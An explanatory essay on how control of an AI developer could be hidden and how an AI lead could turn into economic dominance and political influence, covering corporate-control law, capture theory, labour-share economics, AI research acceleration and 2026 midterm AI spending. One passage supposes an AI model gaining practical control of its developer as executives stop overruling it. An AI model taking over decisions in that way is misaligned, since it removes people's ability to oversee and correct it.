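# How AI could concentrate economic and political power, and whether outsiders would notice who controls an AI developer

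## What it means to control a developer or capture a government

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, which write text and software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. Only a few companies can do this, because it takes hard-to-find researchers and huge numbers of specialised chips. If these models come to do much of a country's paid work, or much of its government's work, whoever decides what a leading developer does could gain unusual economic and political power. How much power could a developer gain, and would people outside the company know who really held it?

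Both questions turn on two words, control and capture, that lawyers and political scientists have argued over for about a century.

### Legal control and practical control

Fernhill, an invented company, trains one of the world's best AI models. Its shares carry 100 votes in total. Vera, the founder and chief executive, has 40 of them, and three investment funds have 20 each. The shareholders elect the board of directors by majority, and the board hires and fires the chief executive. Fernhill rents nearly all its computing power from a cloud company, Orrin, which owns no shares but can end the contract at thirty days' notice.

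Legal control is the power that comes with votes and board seats. Choosing Fernhill's board takes 51 votes, and nobody has that many. Vera needs one of the three funds to vote with her, and the funds can outvote her only if all three agree.

Practical control is the power to decide what a company does by other means, usually because the company cannot work without something, such as money, computing power or a few key staff. Orrin could stop Fernhill's training within about a month. A head of research whose whole team would leave with her could do nearly as much damage. Neither necessarily controls Fernhill, because being able to halt a company does not by itself let someone decide what it does. Orrin would gain practical control once Fernhill's managers started asking Orrin's permission before making any large decision.

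American judges have disagreed about what counts as control of a company. Laster (2026), in *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control*, describes two schools in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Judges of the formal school look mainly at voting power and ask who controls the board, while judges of the functional school ask who controls the company's actual conduct and also count contracts, senior posts and past dealings. Laster traces the functional view to 1912, when the US Supreme Court found that the Union Pacific railroad controlled another company with well under half its stock, partly because Union Pacific's president had also become president of that company. Twenty years later, the scholars Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means concluded that 15% of the shares could be enough if the rest were spread among many small holders, and that a person might conceivably control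 a company without owning any shares.

In 2025 Delaware's legislature took the formal side. Under its new statute, a shareholder without a majority needs at least a third of the voting power to count as controlling. Laster is not a neutral historian of this dispute: he sits on the Delaware court in question and decided some of the functional cases himself. But the other statutes he surveys do support him, and one set of federal rules shows how little the percentages can matter. When the US government screens foreign investments, it applies the definition in the eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, under which control is the power to decide important matters "whether or not exercised", through shares, board seats, contracts, informal arrangements or other means. The rule comes with worked examples:

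- An investor with 7% of the votes and the right to terminate the company's significant contracts has control.
- So does an investor with 9% and a veto over the dismissal of senior executives.
- An investor with 13%, one of seven board seats and only standard minority protections does not.
- In a partnership where two passive partners hold 49% each and a general partner with 2% takes all the important decisions, the general partner alone has control.

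The functional view is more useful for an AI developer. The controller is the person, group, state or AI system that can decide what the developer does on important matters. The eCFR list of such matters includes budgets, major contracts, choosing senior managers, handling secret technical information, and hiring and firing staff with access to critical technology. For an AI developer, another important matter is how its models behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), for instance, sets out the values and conduct the company intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses the document in training. Someone who could rewrite such a document could change how the assistant behaves for every user without changing the budget or the board.

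### Hidden control

Hidden control is control by someone other than the person outsiders believe is in charge. Suppose that one man, Keel, supplied the money behind all three of Fernhill's funds, and that their managers vote as he asks. Keel now has 60 votes. The share register lists three unrelated funds and newspapers write profiles of Vera, but Keel can replace her at the next shareholders' meeting. Keel is the beneficial owner of those shares, meaning the natural person who ultimately owns or controls them, whatever name is on the register. The funds are his nominees, meaning they hold the shares in their own names on his behalf.

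In two of the eCFR examples, an American investor owns half of a company and five unrelated foreign investors share the other half equally. The five control the company if they have an informal arrangement to vote together, but not otherwise. The share register is the same in both cases, so an outsider who could read all of it still couldn't tell whether the foreign investors had control.

The British legal term "shadow director" comes close to describing Keel. Section 251 of the Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as a person on whose directions or instructions a company's directors are "accustomed to act". Giving professional advice, or guidance as a government minister, does not by itself make someone a shadow director. Witney, writing on the duties of shadow directors, observes that the test is quite hard to meet, since it is not enough for directors to seek an outsider's advice.

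The word "accustomed" also implies a habit, whereas the American rule covers power that nobody has used yet. Suppose Keel has never given an instruction, because Vera has so far done what he wanted anyway. He controls Fernhill under the American rule but is probably not a shadow director under the British one, and there are no orders for anyone to find.

### Who the controller might be

A founder is the most obvious person to control a developer, and may need few shares to do so. In a 1930s Delaware case that Laster retells, Charles Guth ran the company Loft with probably about 11% of its stock. The judge doubted that more than two of the directors would have dared to question him. Executives can also control a company as a group. In 2019, another Delaware judge found after a trial that two brothers controlled a company because they were its founders and senior executives and dominated its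 independent directors.

Lenders, like shareholders, can control a company. In a 2022 case, the court thought it reasonably conceivable that a creditor who owned no stock controlled the debtor, because the creditor held a proxy (a right to cast other people's votes) over 83% of the voting power.

A state has more ways to control a developer than any private party does. It can buy shares, hold a "special share" that carries extra rights, or act through companies and agencies that look separate. Because of that last possibility, US officials who screen foreign investors consider whether several of them answer to one government. A government may also direct a developer openly by statute, which can amount to control, but in that case everyone can see who is giving the orders.

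An AI system might also control a developer. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that AI systems have no property rights, no legal liability and no seat in any institution, so they cannot have legal control at present. Practical control is harder to rule out. Vera and her board might consult Fernhill's own model about every budget, appointment and product release, find its advice good, and after two years stop overruling it. The model would then be making the important decisions, though no shareholder had voted for that. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, includes a related scenario in which people hand so many decisions to tools from two AI companies that the companies' owners gain influence over everyone else. Such influence belongs to the owners if they still choose what the model recommends, and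 to the model if they don't.

### Lobbying, regulatory capture and state capture

Whoever controls an AI developer has limited power as long as a government can restrain the company. Companies try to influence governments, and most of the time this is legitimate. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, call industry participation an important part of making AI policy. They also describe the danger that industry co-opts the rules so that private welfare comes before public welfare.

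Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler thought this was normal, writing that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people allege capture far too easily. They want anyone who alleges it to first state what the public interest is, in terms that argument or evidence could refute, and then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest. They also want evidence that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause a good part of it.

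A rule that benefits an industry is weak evidence of capture by itself. A safety rule might help Fernhill because small rivals cannot afford to comply, and still be a good rule. Carpenter and Moss give a historical example of people inferring capture from too little evidence. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek the repeal of federal railroad regulation because the regulators would come to share the railroads' view over time. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it contains only a prediction by an interested party.

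Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases, since companies seldom publish their intentions. The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests defining it by the purpose of the statutes a legislature has passed, but this works less well for a technology on which it has passed few. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* uses a broader definition of capture that includes the ways large AI companies control the public narrative. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, that control would be evidence of effort, but someone would still have to show that policy changed.

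Capture also varies in strength. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than it would be without the regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it entirely.

In state capture, firms pay officials to shape laws and other rules. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000) developed the idea in *Seize the State, Seize the Day*, using a 1999 survey of firms in formerly communist countries. They distinguished it from influence, in which firms shape the rules without paying, and from administrative corruption, in which firms bribe officials over how they apply existing rules. In countries where state capture was widespread, the firms that engaged in it did well, but growth across the whole business sector was about ten percentage points lower over three years.

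Kaufmann (2024) has since broadened the definition in *State Capture Matters*. He argues that capture can be entirely legal, because the captors may have shaped the laws that would otherwise forbid it, and that politicians and parties can be captors as well as firms. His index of 172 countries suggests that rich countries have relatively more state capture than the usual measures of corruption would imply.

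| What Fernhill does | What to call it |
| --- | --- |
| Argues at public hearings against a licensing rule for AI models | Lobbying |
| Pays an inspector to overlook a breach of the rule | Administrative corruption |
| Works on the licensing agency until it decides case after case in Fernhill's favour, against the rule's purpose | Regulatory capture |
| Has the licensing law itself written so that no rival can ever qualify, at the public's expense | State capture |

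The table's first and last rows are not as distinct as they look. A definition that doesn't require payment or illegality depends on "undue" influence that benefits a few at society's expense, and people will disagree about what is undue. One practical sign of undue influence is that the losers cannot reopen the matter in court, at an election, or before the same committee a year later.

### When concentrated power is a harm

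Size alone is a poor test of whether concentrated power is dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration does not by itself show that catastrophe or permanent loss of power for everyone else will follow. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Spreading powerful AI widely also creates a problem, because many holders are harder to monitor than a few. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) reaches a similar view about concentration from human rights law. It considers the worst cases to be those where the people affected cannot understand a decision, negotiate terms, switch to another provider or obtain a review.

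Concentrated power is a harm when nobody can contest the decisions of those who hold it, correct their mistakes or remove them. This definition is narrower than the one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which also covers the unequal distribution of AI's benefits. The narrower definition leaves out inequality, which may well be bad, because a society that can still vote, sue and legislate can act to reduce it.

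A weakness of the test is that it describes a developer's power at only one moment. Capture matters mainly because a developer whose power can be corrected this year can use that time to weaken the courts, regulators and competitors that would correct it.

### Power and secrecy can come apart

Suppose Keel does not exist, and Fernhill's model runs the tax office, the power grid and half the country's businesses. Vera then has enormous power, and everyone knows she has it. The East India Company was in roughly this position when it governed much of India under directors whose names were public.

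If Keel is back in place but Fernhill is a smaller company that makes a modest program for transcribing dentists' notes, control of Fernhill is thoroughly hidden, but hardly anyone outside has reason to care. Outsiders can't tell from secrecy alone how much power is being hidden. American and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a fairly small Swiss maker of cipher machines. Its ownership mattered because governments trusted those machines with their secrets.

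The combination is worse than either part, because a remedy has to reach whoever holds control. If Fernhill runs the tax office and Keel has the 60 votes, a court can order Vera's removal for misconduct, but Keel will still choose the board that appoints her successor.

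## How a lead in AI could become economic dominance

Before a developer like Fernhill could dominate an economy, income would have to move from people who work (labour) to people who own machines, chips and software (capital). The developer would also have to take a large part of that capital income. If capital earned 84% of a country's income but ten thousand firms divided it evenly, no single owner would have much power. If Fernhill took a tenth of all capital income, it would have 3.5% of national income when capital's share was 35% and 8.4% when it was 84%, either of which is far more than any election campaign costs.

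### From labour to capital

Economists often describe the shift with a production function, a formula for how much an economy produces from its inputs. A common one is:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is the weight on capital, between 0 and 1. The number r describes how well capital can substitute for labour. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use about 2% more capital per worker.

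In a competitive market, firms pay for each unit of an input what the last unit adds to output. Capital's share of income is then aK^r divided by [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r].

In an example with a = 0.35 and L = 1, capital grows from 1 to 100. Capital's share starts at 35% whatever the elasticity, because 1 raised to any power is 1. If the elasticity is 2, then r is 0.5, so K^r rises to 10 and the capital term rises to 3.5. The labour term stays at 0.65, so capital's share rises to 3.5/4.15, or about 84%. If the elasticity is 0.5, then r is −1, so K^r falls to 0.01, the capital term falls to 0.0035, and capital's share falls to about 0.5%.

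With the low elasticity, the economy resembles a bakery with a hundred ovens and one baker. Another oven is worth almost nothing, and the baker can ask for nearly all the revenue. With the high elasticity, the ovens can run with little help from a baker.

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) fitted this function to US data from 1954 to 2019 and to shorter records from eleven other industrialised countries. They estimated an elasticity of 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the others. Here is the example again with these two estimates added. Total wages start at 0.65 and output at 1.

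| Elasticity | Capital's share when K = 100 | Output | Total wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 84% | 17.2 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 35% | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.92 | 27% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.72 | 8% | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Wages rise in every row, even where labour's share collapses. The average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per hour, so the wage can rise while the share falls if output per hour grows enough. Autor and Kausik think something like this has already happened on a small scale. They attribute about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share, and estimate that a further fall would raise average wages in all twelve countries.

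This is more reassuring about wages than about power. In the top row, wages grow about fourfold while capital owners' income grows more than fortyfold. The wage result also assumes competition. If labour's share falls because dominant firms use their market power, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall too, so their result doesn't cover the case where Fernhill has become a monopolist.

Both of their elasticity estimates are below 1. Taken literally, this means that accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income, so the danger would go away by itself. But the estimates come from decades when people mostly operated the machines, and the one for the eleven countries is imprecise enough to allow an elasticity slightly above 1. Automation also changes the weight a, which Autor and Kausik interpret as capital's share of tasks. For example, this share rises when software takes over bookkeeping.

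If capital (K) and labor (L) both equal 1, raising a from 0.35 to 0.95 increases capital's share of income to 95% and cuts total wages from 0.65 to 0.05, regardless of the elasticity of substitution between them. If capital then grows to 100 and the elasticity is 0.5, capital's share falls to 16% and total wages rise to about 14. Wages can therefore fall sharply when automation advances faster than investment, then rise far above their original level if enough capital accumulates and some tasks still need people.

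### Whether the owners of models or of chips would collect

The simple function treats all capital alike. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, separate AI software from physical capital, which includes chips and robots. In their model, production needs both physical capital and cognitive work, and neither can easily replace the other. People or AI can do the cognitive work, and the results depend on how well AI substitutes for people:

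- If AI remains a tool, or can do only some of the essential tasks by itself, human work stays scarce. AI's share of income rises for a while and then falls towards zero, and people keep a stable share.
- If AI can do every essential task, the human share falls towards zero. The share of AI software also falls towards zero, perhaps after a temporary surge, and the share of physical capital approaches 100%.

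The software's owner can copy it onto any suitable chip at almost no cost, so the software stops being scarce, while the chips and robots stay scarce. On this account, a developer that only trained models would earn a very high income for a while, then lose most of it to whoever owned the hardware. In Fernhill's case, that would be Orrin, the cloud company.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) assumes nearly the opposite, that the trained model and the brand are scarce. Anyone can lease similar chips, so competition drives down the return on hardware, and the model's owner collects a rent, meaning income above what competition would allow. The simulation uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 between workers and machines, and sets the rent at about an eighth of the economy's output. If the rent grows as automation spreads, it reaches a quarter of output, or nearly half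 in the extreme case. In a country that imports its AI, foreign owners end up with about 70% of the capital stock, or almost all of it if the rent keeps growing.

Those numbers are huge, but Wossnig assumed the rent behind them. It is a 25% markup on the value that cognitive work adds, which Wossnig calls illustrative and bases loosely on evidence about markups at dominant US firms. Without it, competition leaves no lasting surplus in the simulation. An eighth of output would make a single AI company richer than most governments. Three equal companies would get about 4% each, and probably less once they started undercutting one another.

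The two papers differ on whether the best model or the supply of chips will be hard to copy in the long run. A developer that owned its own chips would profit in either case, so this is the most important kind of developer to monitor.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, examine how further automation would be funded. Part of the investment comes from workers' savings, which automation may shrink. Edhan and Hellman define "breakaway" as the point at which the savings of people who own capital and AI cover the whole cost of further automation.

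Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, the owners receive 60 and save 40% of it, and continuing to automate costs 30. The owners save only 24, so the other 6 has to come from workers. If the owners' income rises to 80, they save 32 and can cover the cost without workers' money. This would be true even if total output fell to 95, as long as the owners received 80 of it. Edhan and Hellman find that more AI labour always increases the owners' savings, but that it raises or lowers workers' income depending on how closely AI can replace workers.

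Before breakaway, owners who impoverished workers would lose some of their own funding. Afterwards they would not, and they might no longer need workers' labor either. But breakaway concerns owners as a group, and there could be millions of them.

### How one company could pull ahead

None of these models explains why one company, rather than ten, would collect the income. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave market structure open, and Wossnig assumes the market stays concentrated. The usual explanations are scale, computing power, usage data, and AI that speeds up AI research.

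Having more customers is an advantage because training a model costs the same however many people use it. If Fernhill and a rival each spend $10 billion on training, and Fernhill has 100 million customers while the rival has 10 million, Fernhill needs to recover $100 from each customer and the rival needs $1,000. Growiec and colleagues think that high training costs, together with the ease of copying software, push the industry towards natural monopoly. But once several companies have paid for training, each would rather sell slightly above the cost of running its model than not sell. Prices can then fall towards that cost, leaving every company unable to recover what it spent on training.

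Computing power could reinforce a lead, since revenue buys chips, chips make better models, and better models bring in more revenue. But a rival can raise money from investors and rent chips before it has any revenue. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert compares closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He is surprised that the best closed models have not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers have.

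Lambert thinks usage data might help closed developers. When a programmer accepts or rejects a coding assistant's suggestion, the assistant's developer can use that reaction to train the next version. The maker of an open-weight model gets much less of this data, because many users run the model on other companies' computers. Lambert calls learning from such data the first clear technical area in which closed labs could dominate. The mechanism is plausible, but so far it is mostly a prediction.

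AI that speeds up AI research is the mechanism most likely to produce a runaway lead. The best evidence about it comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

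The doubling is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Outsiders can't check much of the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. If that is right, the redacted information is part of the company's lead.

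In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets the METR report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace, plausibly caused by AI. Anthropic was slightly more cautious in its filing to sell shares to the public, where it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

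Faster research widens a lead only if rivals don't speed up too. Suppose Fernhill is three months ahead of a competitor, and both make one month of progress each month. If Fernhill doubles its speed and the competitor doesn't, after a year Fernhill is 15 months ahead, measured at the original pace. If both double their speed, the gap stays the same size, but the competitor can cover it in six weeks instead of three months. METR's study covered only one company, so it doesn't show which of these is happening.

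### The market in late 2026

No developer dominates the market so far. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of model capability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led that index with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra was ahead in mathematics and behind in software engineering. Both companies then released new models, and Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) places Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index, roughly tied.

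Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or eight points on its index.

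These figures may understate how far behind the open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can more easily train for public tests, deliberately or not, than for private ones. All such comparisons also leave out models that developers have built but not released, so a company could be further ahead than outsiders can see.

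Still, rivals even ten months behind limit what a leader can charge. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model went on sale in October at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, against 58 for Opus and 53 for both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A customer who can get nearly the same quality at half the price doesn't have to pay a monopolist's markup. The gap in quality used to be much wider. On older benchmarks, normalised by the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 76 and its open-weight contemporary Llama 2 about 40.

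The leading developers also aren't collecting the rent that Wossnig assumes. As Wossnig acknowledges, they run at a loss and do not expect steady profits until about 2029 or 2030. OpenAI reportedly spends well over a dollar for each dollar it takes in. The simulation models the rent in a mature market, which investors are betting will develop.

The losses are harder to interpret than the narrow gaps. They might mean that competition has made high profits impossible, or that companies are accepting losses now to gain a monopoly later. Growiec and colleagues suspect that AI companies are deliberately keeping prices low to grow quickly. Companies' accounts look the same under either explanation, so the test is whether the survivors can raise prices after weaker rivals give up. Downloadable models would make raising prices difficult, because people could keep using a bankrupt company's model.

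The shift from labour to capital also depends on AI doing whole jobs, and current models do worse at that than on benchmarks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded them as they would grade a colleague. The best two scored 65% on average. When Hong repeated the exercise with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, neither met the standard for an employee. Epoch is a small organisation with unusual work, but the graders knew exactly what a good result looked like, which is rare in such tests.

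### How fast this could change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, and speeding them up means reforming the institutions that run and regulate them. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), comparing AI to electricity and the internet.

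If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a short lead is worth little. A bank that needs three years to reorganise around AI has time to compare suppliers, and the model that was three months ahead at the start will be obsolete before the bank finishes. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it hard for one company to charge much for access.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published a very different forecast on the same day. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to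 automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

Their forecast contains a reply to the argument about slow institutions. An AI developer can use AI in its own research without waiting for banks or hospitals to adopt it, and it can reorganise in weeks. If each improvement in its AI speeds up the next, its lead could grow a great deal before the rest of the economy has adapted. Slow adoption elsewhere would then delay the developer's income but wouldn't protect its competitors.

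How much weight this deserves depends largely on METR's report, which Lifland and colleagues name as their biggest single source. They calculate from it that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, then project forward in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's figure, gives early 2027. The rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several of the methods use data from the same company over the same few months.

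Kapoor and colleagues object that METR's estimate is mainly about tasks with checkable answers, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. That is a real problem for the faster forecast, because a superhuman researcher has to choose good questions as well as answer them. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, and a better result would be stronger evidence for that forecast than another benchmark record.

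The forecasters' record doesn't settle it either, because they have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed their scenario predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, barely changed their dates. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the acceleration they inferred three months later had less than a 4% chance of happening.

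Even if the fast forecast is correct, a developer with thousands of superhuman researchers would still need chips to run them on, and customers, factories or the financial markets to turn their discoveries into income. It might also lose its lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if a US company trains such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it, and possibly the finished model.

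## How money and dependence become political influence

Suppose Fernhill pulls ahead of its rivals and earns several percent of its country's income. Vera now wants a law requiring a licence to train large AI models, on terms only Fernhill can meet. She could pay for election campaigns, lobby the people already in office, hire former officials, give officials technical knowledge they lack, or sell the government systems it can't easily replace. Voters can see the election spending fairly easily, but the other methods are much harder to see.

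### Why a small industry can beat a large public

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy. The state can force people to pay and obey, which no company can do. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hamper substitutes for its products, or fix prices. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, explain that Stigler expected firms to prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because newcomers would take a share of any subsidy. In return, the firms provide campaign contributions, fund-raising, jobs for party members and help getting supporters to the polls.

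An industry can prevail over the public, despite having far fewer votes, when each household has little at stake. Suppose Vera's licensing law would be worth $500 million a year to Fernhill and would cost each of 100 million households $6 a year in higher prices, or $600 million in total. The law would make the country poorer, and fully informed households would vote it down. But a household that spends an evening studying the law gives up more than $6 worth of time, and its one vote or letter will almost never decide the outcome. If other people defeat the law, the household saves its $6 anyway. Most households therefore do nothing, while Fernhill has reason to spend up to $500 million to get the law passed.

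An industry of fifty equal firms has a milder version of the same problem, since each firm would like the others to pay for the lobbying. A single dominant developer doesn't have this problem.

The economist Sam Peltzman extended the theory in 1976. In his version, politicians want support from consumers as well as industry, so they favour the industry only until the next favour would lose them more support than it gains. They reach that point sooner when an issue is in the news every day, because voters then learn about it without effort.

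Stigler's evidence was thin. He found, for example, that US states tended to license larger occupations earlier, which he took as a sign of those occupations' political strength. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states may have licensed occupations earlier where the public most needed protection from bad practitioners. Within about a decade of his article, the United States had also deregulated airlines and trucking and imposed environmental rules that industry opposed. His theory gives a good reason to expect industry to have an advantage, but it doesn't establish how often industry wins.

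### Election spending in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections on November 3, 2026 were the first large test of AI money in politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million before the elections. The money went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors.

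The two main networks opposed each other. The details below come from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), an analysis for The Intercept.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
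| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without adequate federal ones |
| Large known donors | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic ($20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action); its chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
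| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |

Anthropic stipulated that nobody could use its gift to the nonprofit on elections.

Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates. At least $21 million of that was spent for or against one candidate for a Manhattan seat in Congress, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI regulation bill. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and groups on Public First's side spent $15–19 million for him, with the total varying by source.

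Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost. But Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores, and told Anthropic and OpenAI that he wouldn't take direction from them.

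Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Those who push for regulation without consulting the industry can expect attacks from Leading the Future, and those who lead the push can expect help from Public First. Election results are a poor measure of this signal because its main effect would be to deter nervous legislators from introducing bills.

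Other primaries had mixed results. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad presenting the congressional candidate Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" that never explicitly mentioned AI. Gober won the nomination. In Utah, the White House had pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he campaigned openly against AI money and also won.

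By the general election, the AI groups were mostly avoiding close races. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's biggest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina. Its super PACs spent $4.8 million there backing the Republican Darline Graham, according to Stan. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

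The day after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the combined results for AI and cryptocurrency groups that had spent money on it. The side they backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner by then. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones.

Most of that was crypto money. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, whereas White's figures for individual races show AI groups spending about $7 million in total, across only six of the nine losses. The combined count also lumps together AI groups that may want different results. In Colorado, Public First's network helped to unseat a Republican congressman, and White doubts that the other AI super PACs regard this as a victory. AI groups did badly in the few close races they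 entered, but the industry hasn't yet spent as much on such races as crypto has.

### Why wins in safe seats prove little

Sledge traces the model for the AI super PACs to Fairshake, a network of crypto super PACs. After the midterms, a Fairshake spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

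A network that backed the same 74 favourites and picked its side in the other 18 races by tossing a coin would, on average, win 83 of 92 races, a success rate of 90%, without changing any result.

A group can have a poor record in close races even if its money helps, because groups often spend most where their candidate is in trouble. For example, $5 million might turn a ten-point defeat into a four-point one. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar races with and without the money.

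Donations to safe candidates aren't necessarily wasted. White thinks they buy or reward loyalty, and a legislator with a safe seat may be voting on AI for the next twenty years.

### Who gets paid, and who pays

Political committees in the United States must report whom they pay. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. American Mission reported spending $17.4 million through one of them, Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big reported spending $21.3 million through another, Lantern Production Consultants. The payments covered services ranging from ad production to consulting. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that both companies registered on the same day and gave mail centres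 as their addresses.

The watchdog Campaign Legal Center argues in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) that these are shell companies meant to conceal the real suppliers. Leading the Future says that its tactics are legal. The Federal Election Commission, which would have to decide, had too few members in October to act on the complaint.

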